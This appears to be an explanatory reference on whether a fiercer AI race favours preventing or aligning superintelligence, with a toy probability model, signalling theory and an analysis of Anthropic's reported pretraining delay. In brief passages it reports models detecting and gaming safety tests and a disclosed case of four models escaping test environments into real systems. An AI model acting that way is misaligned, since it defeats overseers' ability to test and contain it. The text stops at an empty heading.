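# What the intensity of the AI race implies for preventing or aligning superintelligence

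## The choice between prevention and alignment

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies have made it their stated goal. Many people in the field think it could lead to catastrophe, including human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al.) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

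Someone who wants to lower that risk can try to stop or delay the development of superintelligence (prevention) or try to make it safe for when it arrives (alignment). Most people who worry about superintelligence want some of both. But each dollar or year of work goes to only one of them, and the right split depends partly on how hard companies and states are racing one another. People who agree that the race is fierce still draw opposite conclusions from it.

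### What the words cover

Unclear terms have caused trouble before. In 2023, a group of forecasters and activists who all thought AI was dangerous debated whether to pause it. According to *Pause For Thought*, an account of the debate, they could not agree on what a pause was. Proposals ranged from a six-month break to a total stop that might last decades. David Manheim, a participant, later concluded that many opponents had been arguing against something the supporters did not have in mind.

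Definitions of superintelligence differ mostly in degree. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours a halt, define it as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The preamble to a 2025 public statement, reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, sets a slightly lower threshold of "essentially all" such tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They suggest that superintelligence might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs.

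The line between AGI and superintelligence may matter less than one would expect. An AGI could do AI research, and if it sped that research up enough, superintelligence might follow within months or a few years. Scher and colleagues would therefore halt development before anyone has an AGI that could automate the research. So a campaign against superintelligence may in practice be a campaign against considerably weaker systems.

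A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly qualify, but it is less clear which other companies do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto thought in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that the rest would struggle to catch up. The number of frontier developers matters because two companies can reach an understanding more easily than 12.

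Prevention means trying to keep anyone from building superintelligence, chiefly through law or international agreement, until its developers can show that it is safe. The best-known public call for prevention is the 2025 statement organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed the political strategist Steve Bannon as a signatory. The signatories called for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories.

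Signing takes little effort. Drafting a treaty is a better example of prevention work, and Scher and colleagues have written the full text of one. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. These limits are severe. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier when it was released, took about four times the permitted maximum to train. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

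Alignment is technical work to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend and stay under human control. It is difficult because developers train a model by rewarding the behaviour they want. As Rendall and colleagues explain, this leaves open why the model behaves that way, since many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A typical alignment study tests whether a model that behaves well under examination behaves the same way elsewhere. Such testing has become harder because frontier models can often detect it and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

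Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it, to give safety work more time. The term came into wider use in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for these tools to be prepared, not for development to slow now.

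Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, then took up the term in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Under pacing, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei stressed that this does not mean halting model training. His first concrete step was to give third-party evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's. By November, he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with them, and he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone who supports pacing may therefore oppose prevention.

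Prevention and alignment are also less opposed than the word "choice" suggests. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would last until researchers have solved the critical alignment problems, so somebody has to be working on them. Nearly all alignment researchers would welcome more time. The dispute is over which of the two approaches should get additional effort.

### Who has to choose

Funders face the question most directly, because money can be redirected fastest. A forum post from an earlier stage of the AI boom, *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, put all spending on AI safety at between $100 million and $200 million a year, which is small by the industry's standards. At that scale, one large foundation can shift the balance between the two strategies by itself. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, an individual donor had come to think, with some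 confidence, that a moratorium on frontier development was probably the best political outcome, and had given money to the protest group PauseAI US. Tax rules can make it harder to move money between the two uses. In the United States, gifts to a research charity are tax-deductible, but gifts to the kind of nonprofit that may lobby without tight limits are not.

Advocacy groups have staff time, access to legislators and limited public attention. A group that uses its one meeting with a senator to argue for a treaty can't also use it to ask for research funding. Only governments can legislate, control exports and negotiate with other states, and they can also fund alignment research. They are usually constrained by political effort rather than money.

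The choice between prevention and alignment is hardest for researchers choosing a career, because they have to guess further ahead than donors do. A donor can change course next year if the race turns out differently than expected, but someone who has spent five years learning to study the inside of neural networks will not easily become a treaty negotiator.

### Racing and moving fast

Race intensity is how strongly developers or states trade caution for speed because they fear a rival will get there first. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, imagines the only AI company in existence, which knows that AI will transform the world as the internet did. The essay argues that this company would take its time building data centres. It would wait for some revenue, see how the liquid cooling performed and put the power plants in the right places. How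 much faster real companies build is a rough measure of what competition adds.

Amodei attributes the acceleration he saw from the summer of 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI. A developer with no competitors could get the same help and also progress very fast, so rapid gains on capability tests are poor evidence of a race. It is better to ask what a developer would do differently if it no longer had rivals.

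Nobody can directly observe how intense the race is. The signatories of the July petition described every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They are insiders and ought to know, but they were also asking for coordination, which gave them a reason to stress that no company could act by itself. Pressure on companies also doesn't necessarily mean that states are racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own controls on chip exports, which would be odd if it were determined to win.

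Four kinds of observable indicator help fill the gap. Capital expenditure, the money that companies put into data centres, chips and power, indicates how much they will stake on being early. National programmes and official rhetoric help show whether governments treat AI as a contest with a rival state. Changes to a developer's safety commitments show what it will give up when caution puts it at a disadvantage. Reactions to competitive shocks, sudden events such as a rival's release or pause, show whether a developer follows, hurries or holds back when the apparent order of the leaders changes. Some of these indicators demand far more from the actor than others (for example, a data centre costs far more than a speech), so they deserve different degrees of trust.

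### Two inferences from the same race

If the indicators all show that the race has grown fiercer, one inference is that a safe outcome has become less likely and that prevention is therefore urgent. Rendall and colleagues argue that developing AGI is quicker and easier without regard for safety, and that if every party places enormous value on being first, there will be less time to solve the alignment problem, people and money will move away from safety research, and programmers will feel pressure to loosen restraints. Rivals will also find it harder to cooperate on safety. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), drew the same conclusion: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

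People who accept these steps can still disagree about the remedy. Scher and colleagues consider a halt the only acceptable remedy. Rendall and colleagues want to avert the race, but they expect better algorithms to make any restriction ineffective in the long run, and they put much of their hope in shared safety research.

The other inference is that nobody will stop in so fierce a race, so effort should go to alignment. Prevention works only if everyone who could build superintelligence complies. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might be about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The more each party fears losing, the less likely it is to hold back, and a campaign for a ban that never comes may protect no one. On this view, alignment research is useful whoever wins, provided the winner uses it. After President Trump rejected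 a slowdown and Chinese state media denounced the idea as an attempt to hold China back, Alberto concluded that even the milder proposal of pacing was not going to happen. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued more combatively in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead, in part because a country with a comfortable lead can use some of that time to work on alignment.

If a frontier developer announced its largest data-centre budget ever, both supporters of prevention and supporters of alignment could use the news in their arguments. The forum post on alignment funding and regulation argues from similar figures. When it was written, four technology companies were spending $235 billion a year on infrastructure, mostly for AI, which was more than a thousand times the post's estimate for safety. The post estimates that to double the time available for alignment research, governments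 might have to delay these companies by ten years, at an expected cost to them of about $5 trillion. Companies that do not believe in the danger will not accept such a loss, which favours asking them for alignment money instead. Axios similarly lists the buildout, which it calls the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, among the obstacles to a slowdown.

An advocate of prevention can read the same announcement as a reason to campaign for a ban before the data centres are built. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer it takes to reach an agreement, the more likely it is that hardware will have spread too widely for inspectors to monitor. They don't tie this warning to a particular budget, but a data-centre budget buys the kind of hardware they mean.

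Both readings are right about how intense the race is. The first concerns how likely a campaign for prevention is to succeed, and the second concerns what happens if it comes late or fails. Both can be true, in which case the implications of the race's intensity depend on which effect is larger. Manheim came to believe that the great majority of disagreements in the 2023 debate were over predictions rather than values, which is somewhat encouraging because evidence can correct predictions.

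When using news about the race to set a budget, it helps to work in a fixed order. The first step is to model the choice, which shows which quantities the news could change. The second is to grade the signals by what their senders give up to send them, and the third is to read the four indicators. These help show what kind of race it is, who is in it and what they think they would win, so that both inferences can be tested against the evidence. The last step is to set thresholds for moving money or people. These should be written down before the next announcement, because almost any announcement will look to readers like support for what they already preferred.

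## How a fiercer race changes the value of each strategy

A small model helps explain why people who agree about the race disagree about how to spend the next dollar. The model was created for this reference, and its numbers are made up only to show how the arithmetic works.

### The formula

Let p be the chance that prevention holds, and let a be the chance that alignment succeeds if prevention fails. A good outcome can then come about in two ways. Prevention may hold, which has probability p, or it may fail and alignment may work anyway, which has probability (1 − p)a. The chance of a good outcome, S, is the sum:

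S = p + (1 − p)a

With p at 0.30 and a at 0.50, S is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50, or 0.65.

Someone with money or staff to place needs to know the marginal value of each strategy, which is how much S rises with one more unit of effort. The unit could be a million dollars or ten years of somebody's work, provided it is the same for both strategies. Suppose that one unit of prevention effort raises p by a small amount. This helps only where alignment would have failed, because otherwise things would have gone well without it. The gain in p therefore counts at a rate of (1 − a). Extra alignment work, in turn, helps only if prevention fails, so the gain in a counts at a rate of (1 − p). Differentiating S with respect to p and a gives the same result:

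Marginal value of prevention = (1 − a) × gain in p

Marginal value of alignment = (1 − p) × gain in a

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) applies the same structure to extinction risks in general. It describes three layers of defence and multiplies the chances that a threat gets through each one. Here there are two layers, prevention and alignment, and the chance of a bad outcome is (1 − p)(1 − a). Halving any factor halves the total risk, so the paper recommends asking which factor can be halved the most times. A factor close to 1 may be very hard to halve. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, for example, hardly anything could keep the damage from becoming global, so the paper favours spending on deflecting asteroids and storing food rather than on containing the damage. If prevention were hopeless in a fierce race, the same reasoning would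 favour working on alignment instead.

### What a race does to the four quantities

The marginal value of each strategy depends on p, on a, and on how much a unit of effort raises each of them. A race can plausibly lower all four quantities. Fear of losing lowers p, and haste lowers a. Each unit of effort can also achieve less. Legislators are harder to persuade if they expect a rival country to benefit from any restraint, so campaigning raises p less. A new safety technique raises a less if the leading company has no time to apply it.

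These changes favour different strategies. A fall in a makes prevention more valuable, since alignment is less likely to succeed, while a fall in p makes alignment more valuable. A fall in either strategy's gain makes that strategy less valuable. So even someone who could measure the intensity of the race perfectly couldn't tell from that alone which strategy should get more money.

The gains are harder to observe than the levels, but some recent writing is relevant. The head of CeSIA, a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that companies already neglect safety measures they know about. The essay cites ratings by SaferAI in which the best company scored 35%, while a company that adopted every best practice in the industry would score 59%. If competition explains the difference, one more technique will add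 little to safety until somebody makes companies use it.

*Ten people on the inside* is more hopeful about alignment in a race. It considers what a handful of safety-minded staff could do inside a competitive company that has no comfortable lead, and argues that they could improve matters substantially by gathering evidence of the risk, making it harder for an AI to escape, and doing alignment research. On that view, alignment work can still help in a race, but the useful work shifts towards measures that a few people can carry out with few resources.

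The evidence on p is mixed too. The CeSIA essay counts 40 members of the US Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Only about three had introduced a bill. These figures suggest that legislators can change their minds, but don't show how much of the change came from advocacy and how much from news of more capable AI. The essay also cites research on doorstep canvassing in which ten-minute conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. It concludes that advocates must repeat themselves a great deal, though its author admits a stake in the matter because the think tank does this kind of work.

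Prevention may also become harder to influence as AI improves. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that the economic incentive to continue grows, and that inspectors would have more trouble catching secret research if one person in a garage could do what once took a team of PhDs. The same prevention effort would then be worth more today than in two years, even if p stayed the same.

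### Three cases

The table works through a calm race and two fierce ones.

| Case | p | a | Gain in p | Gain in a | Value of prevention | Value of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm race | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| Fierce race, prevention still movable | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.0120 | 0.0102 |
| Fierce race, prevention nearly immovable | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0143 |

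In the calm race, a unit of effort changes p and a by the same amount. Effort on alignment is worth more because there is a 70% chance that the world will need alignment, but only a 50% chance that alignment will fail and the outcome will depend on prevention.

In the fierce race where prevention is still movable, all four quantities have fallen. Because alignment is less likely to succeed, a gain in p counts at a rate of 0.80, up from 0.50. Effort on alignment has also lost more of its effect than effort on prevention. Effort on prevention is therefore worth about 18% more than effort on alignment, which is close to a tie given how rough any real estimates would be.

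Where prevention is almost impossible to influence, alignment is worth about five times as much as prevention. A unit of campaigning still changes p, but by less than half a percentage point, and no plausible value of a can make up for that.

The two fierce races call for opposite decisions, though they are about equally dangerous. The overall chance of a good outcome, S, is 0.32 where prevention is movable and 0.335 where it is not, so a forecast of S alone would hardly distinguish them.

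Swapping quantities between the two cases shows which ones are responsible. If the movable case keeps its p and a but takes the gains from the nearly immovable case, alignment is worth four times as much as prevention (0.0128 against 0.0032). If it instead keeps its gains and takes p and a from the nearly immovable case, the order still reverses, but only narrowly, with alignment at 0.0114 and prevention at 0.0105. The levels of p and a can therefore change the result of a close comparison, but the gains can make one strategy worth several times as much as the other.

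This happens because (1 − a) and (1 − p) cannot differ by much unless one strategy is almost certain to succeed. Across the three cases, the ratio between them stays between 0.71 and 0.94. The ratio between the gains ranges from 0.27 to 1.25, and in reality it could be far more extreme, since effort can be entirely wasted. This reasoning doesn't hold for someone who is very optimistic about one strategy. If a were 0.95 and p were 0.30, a unit of prevention effort would have to raise p 14 times as much as a unit of alignment effort raised a for the two to be equally valuable.

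Someone dividing a budget should therefore look more for evidence of how much further effort can still change p and a than for better estimates of p and a themselves. A survey on the likelihood of a treaty only measures p. It would be more useful to learn whether meeting campaigners led legislators to sponsor bills they would otherwise have ignored. For alignment, it would be useful to learn whether any developer changed how it trains its models after outside researchers found a problem.

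### Published attempts at the same comparison

The closest published model is *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (Dickens, 2024), in which an individual donor compared donations to technical research with donations to policy. Policy is broader than prevention, but the policy work he favoured most was advocacy to pause or slow AI. He likened a donation to a vote, which matters only if it breaks a tie. In his model, a donation to alignment research matters only if total spending would otherwise have fallen just short of the cost of solving the problem.

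His median guesses were that alignment would cost about $100 billion to solve and that the world would spend about $1 billion. If he had been confident in both figures, a donation to research would have been almost worthless. But he was very unsure of them, so his ranges for the two overlapped heavily and a donation kept some value. He estimated that policy was about three times as cost-effective as research. That ratio rose above 1,000 with somewhat more pessimistic inputs, and fell below 1 with near-even odds of solving alignment without government intervention.

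The factor of three is weak evidence, because Dickens says his numbers are made up and he had decided to donate to policy before he built the model. The very wide range is more informative, because it shows how strongly the answer depends on beliefs that nobody has yet settled.

His comparison with voting also connects the levels to the gains, which the three cases above treat as separate. Suppose that effort moves each probability along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, slowly near 0 and 1 and fastest in the middle. The gain in p is then proportional to p(1 − p), and the gain in a to a(1 − a). Substituting these gains into the marginal values shows that the value of prevention relative to alignment is p/a multiplied by the steepness of prevention's curve divided by that of alignment's. If both curves were equally steep, the next unit of effort should go to the strategy that was already more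 likely to succeed. Levels would then matter more than they do in the three cases. But nobody knows the steepness either, and measuring it would again require observing what effort achieves.

Funders who consider marginal value mostly compare projects within one kind of work. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes placements at the field's largest funder, where participants assess possible grants by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance roughly corresponds to the weight (1 − p), and the other two to the gain from an extra unit. But the team makes technical grants, so its assessments do not compare an alignment project with a treaty campaign. The CeSIA essay estimates that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for each advocate and recommends parity, or even three advocates for each researcher.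 These ratios cover only governance work and leave out technical alignment researchers.

Some funders back both strategies. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, include speed limits and off-switches for AI as well as safety specifications. The bulletin's rough figures for spending across the field add up to more than $500 million in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion expected in 2026, with some double counting. The bulletin does not divide these totals between governance and technical work.

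Growth on that scale affects the gains because funders tend to pay for the most promising projects first, so each further dollar usually achieves less. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading a large enough budget across every layer with a decent chance of stopping the threat. A small donor can reasonably give everything to the strategy with the higher marginal value. A foundation that spends hundreds of millions of dollars would use up the best opportunities in one strategy, so it should probably split its money between prevention and alignment, unless funding can't change the chance of success for one of them.

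*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* suggests looking for the strategies that need the fewest conditions to succeed, which doesn't require estimating probabilities. It cites a report in which Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared four scenarios and preferred "Off Switch and Halt", which the essay takes to depend on the fewest conditions. Listing conditions is easier than guessing at p, and it can expose a plan that relies on many things going right. But a single condition, such as an agreement between the United States and China, may be harder to meet than five others together. A short list also doesn't show whether a donor can influence the conditions on it.

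### What the model leaves out

The model allows only good and bad outcomes, so it leaves out cases like a ban that lasts ten years and then collapses, or an AI that humans can mostly control. It also counts prevention as a complete success whenever it holds. *Pausing AI is Positive Expected Value* instead assumes that delaying superintelligence until 2100 would raise the chance of it going right from 50% to 70%. On those figures, raising the probability of a delay by one percentage point would add 0.2 points to S, rather than the 0.5 given by the formula.

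The model also ignores the downside of delay, which would postpone whatever medical and economic benefits superintelligence might bring. Dickens thinks this downside justifies haste only for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe very low (below about 0.1%) or cares little about future generations. Anyone who gives it more weight should value prevention somewhat less than the model implies.

The most serious omission is the effect that work on one strategy can have on the other. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that he would support a global pause if everyone shared his view of the risks. He was then at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic. He worried that campaigning for a pause might produce only a partial one. For example, developers might keep improving hardware and algorithms during a temporary ban on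 large training runs. Once the ban ended, they could advance much faster than before, in a more intense international race. Loosely enforced rules might also drive cautious people out of AI development and leave it to reckless ones.

In the model's terms, prevention effort would then lower a. In the fierce race where prevention is still movable, a fall of only about 0.002 in a for each unit of prevention effort would cancel prevention's advantage. The form of the pause matters here. Karnofsky tentatively thought that a moratorium passed by the US legislature with broad public support would probably be good, even if it initially lacked international enforcement. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement were patchy and the next administration were likely to overturn it.

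The strategies can also help each other. A pause may raise a by giving alignment researchers more time, and alignment research can produce evidence that persuades politicians. The head of CeSIA uses a study of misaligned behaviour in frontier models in every presentation to policymakers. Funding such a study raises both p and a, but the formula would count only the gain in a.

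## Telling cheap talk from costly signals

Judging whether developers can still be persuaded or compelled to slow down depends heavily on what they reveal about themselves. They know their intentions better than outsiders do, but they have reasons to misstate them. A company may want regulators to think it is more cautious than it is, or investors to think it is more determined to win. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and their results help show which announcements should change a budget.

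### Why some signals are hard to fake

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considered employers who cannot tell able workers from less able ones before hiring them. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able worker is worth 1. Education teaches nothing useful in this example, and a year of it costs the less able worker 1 but the able worker only 0.5, because able workers find studying easier. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 years of education and 1 to everyone else, able workers will study, since they give up 0.75 to gain 1. Less able workers won't, since they would give up 1.5 for the same gain. Employers can then tell the two groups apart by education alone.

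The signal works because education costs the two groups different amounts. If a year cost everybody 0.5, everybody would study and employers would learn nothing from it. Similarly, an expensive action by an AI company is weak evidence of caution if a reckless company could have afforded it just as easily.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can also carry information. In its main example, a sender knows a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A receiver tries to estimate the number accurately from the sender's report, but the sender wants the estimate to be somewhat too high. Suppose the number is a developer's willingness to slow down, and the developer would like regulators to overestimate it by 0.1. Regulators can't trust an exact figure, because the developer would exaggerate it. But they can trust a report of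 whether the number is above or below 0.3. Regulators who hear "below" estimate 0.15, those who hear "above" estimate 0.65, and no developer would gain by giving the wrong answer. If the developer wants an overestimate of 0.25 or more, regulators can't believe anything it says about its willingness. Cheap talk is therefore most informative when it is vague and the speaker has little to gain from misleading the listener.

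*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), by the political scientist James Fearon, examines how leaders make threats and promises believable. A leader can sink costs by spending money upfront that can't be recovered, for example by mobilising troops. Or a leader can tie their hands by ensuring they will suffer later if they back down, usually by making the commitment in public so that voters will punish a retreat. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also creates a greater risk of war. Leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal, but Fearon acknowledged that real leaders do not always fit the model.

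AI companies use both methods. Money spent on data centres is a sunk cost, and so is time spent not training a model. Anthropic once tied its hands by pledging to stop training if it could not be certain that a sufficiently capable model would be safe, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor quoted a board member who preferred more flexible responses rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". A public promise is a costly signal only if somebody will penalise the company for breaking it.

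Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and added two further kinds of cost. Installment costs fall on the sender over time, for example through continual inspection. Reducible costs fall at the start, but the sender can recover them later. One of their cases was Anthropic, which had held back its Claude chatbot until another company released a similarly capable product. They considered this a costly signal of restraint. Toner was then on the board of OpenAI, a direct competitor, so she had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

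### How far a signal should change a belief

The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here, the first hypothesis is that a developer is willing to slow down even if doing so harms its own interests, and the rival is that it is unwilling. Multiplying the odds that the developer is willing before the observation by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it.

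Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer would slow down, which is odds of 1 to 4. The developer then publishes a statement in favour of slowing down. If 90% of willing developers and 80% of unwilling ones would publish it, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. The odds become 1.125 to 4, and the chance rises to about 22%. If the developer instead takes an action that 40% of willing developers but only 5% of unwilling ones would take, the ratio is 8. The odds become 8 to 4, and the chance rises to about 67%.

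| Observation | Willing developers | Unwilling developers | Likelihood ratio | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the statement | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 22% |
| Declines to make it | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 11% |
| Takes the action | 40% | 5% | 8 | 67% |
| Does not take it | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 14% |

An observer learns more from a developer's refusal to make the statement than from the statement itself, because most developers of either kind make it. With the costly action, an observer learns more when a developer takes it and little when one doesn't, because even most willing developers don't take it.

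The 67% depends heavily on the guess that only 5% of unwilling developers would act this way. If 20% would, the ratio falls from 8 to 2 and the chance falls to 33%. Nobody can calculate these percentages, because nobody has a sample of willing and unwilling developers. Guessing them is still useful, because the reader has to ask what a reckless company would have done in the same position.

The same evidence is also easy to count more than once. Eight independent statements, each with a ratio of 1.125, would together raise the chance from 20% to 39%. But eight speeches by one chief executive about one plan are far from independent, so together they should count for little more than one speech.

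### Six questions to ask of an announcement

These questions help to estimate how likely an unwilling developer would have been to do the same thing.

1. Who pays? A developer that gives up its own revenue or lead reveals more than one that asks for a law whose costs fall mainly on smaller competitors.
2. When do they pay? A cost already paid is better evidence than a promise to pay next year.
3. Can the developer reverse it? A developer can resume training in a day, but it can't recover the weeks it has lost or take back information it has published.
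4. Can outsiders verify it? An unwilling developer can announce a pause that never happens, and this becomes more tempting when nobody could find out.
5. Which audience does it address? Investors, recruits, regulators and rivals want to hear different things. A statement is more credible when its audience will dislike it.
6. What else would explain it? If a developer would have done the same thing for profit, for security or because of a technical problem, the action says little about its willingness to slow down.

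### Anthropic's delay of pretraining

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns patterns from a very large body of data. StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the announcement on the online forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and to improve its alignment, and that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the work again if necessary.

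Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors on 26 October, when it published its S-1, the registration document that a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic said in the S-1 that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property against theft. The newsletter Tech Trenches treats this as the same delay. That is probably right, although the reported disclosure gives only security as the reason, not alignment.

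The filing makes it more likely that the delay happened, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. For this reason, even Tech Trenches, which is scornful of the announcement, believes that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic also warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, but this warning is weaker evidence of a real sacrifice because companies going public commonly list many risks, as finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

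Anthropic also presented itself differently to investors and the public. After a close reading of the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. He also read it as telling investors that, apart from hosting embedded evaluators, it would pace only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, with the shares already sold, Amodei publicly offered the delay as an example of voluntary restraint. Anthropic would have sent a stronger signal by stressing to investors how much they might lose if it were more cautious.

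#### Whether six weeks is a real cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, six weeks would be half of that lead. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all work had stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would have lost about as much progress as it used to make in three months.

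But not all work stopped. Anthropic released two updated models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches, and it could keep improving the models it had already pretrained. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought the delay was sincere but noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost less ground to its closest rival than a six-week delay suggests.

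Anthropic had made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A four-month delay to a finished product is harder to explain as a convenient gap between training runs. How much either delay improved safety is a separate question from what it shows about the company.

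#### Whether anyone could check

Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough.

This is a serious weakness, though faking the delay would carry some risk. Many employees must know roughly when the training run was due to begin, and one commenter on StanislavKrym's post expected somebody to blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. An outside evaluator with access to the schedule could settle the question by confirming both dates. METR had already worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. After earlier pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. The November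 delay was still an ad hoc decision by one company.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei named nobody who would check this, and that the company would decide what counts as exempt safety work rather than capability research. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. The difference roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic might wait if its rivals had to wait too.

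#### What else could explain it

Even a reckless developer has good reason to protect its weights, because a company whose expensive model is stolen loses its lead. So time spent on security barely distinguishes a willing developer from an unwilling one. Time spent on alignment distinguishes them better, but Amodei did not say how the six weeks were split between the two.

Anthropic may have had less choice than Amodei suggested. It disclosed in the S-1 that four of its models had got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting from 10 to 34 hours. After that, some delay for repairs might have been hard to avoid, though Amodei denied any connection. He may also have had a political motive, since he was asking for legislation shortly before a new Congress convened.

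A reputation for caution also helps with hiring. Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of its importance. In the terms of *Decoding Intentions*, some of the cost of a delay is reducible, because the company can offset it by attracting talent. A less scrupulous company might also want a reputation for caution to attract recruits.

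#### The staff moves

The staff moves may be better evidence than the delay itself. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, the teams that train the models and run them for users. Anthropic was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. People who can build frontier models are scarce, and a company determined to win would not readily take them off that work. Inventing the transfers would also be hard, because so many employees would know.

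There are still two reasons for caution. Anthropic gives up less by lending out its pretraining staff while pretraining is on hold. Some of the transferred staff will also work on security, which Anthropic needs for its own sake. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If most of these people are still doing safety work several months after pretraining starts, Anthropic will have borne an installment cost that an unwilling developer would probably have avoided.

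#### The share price

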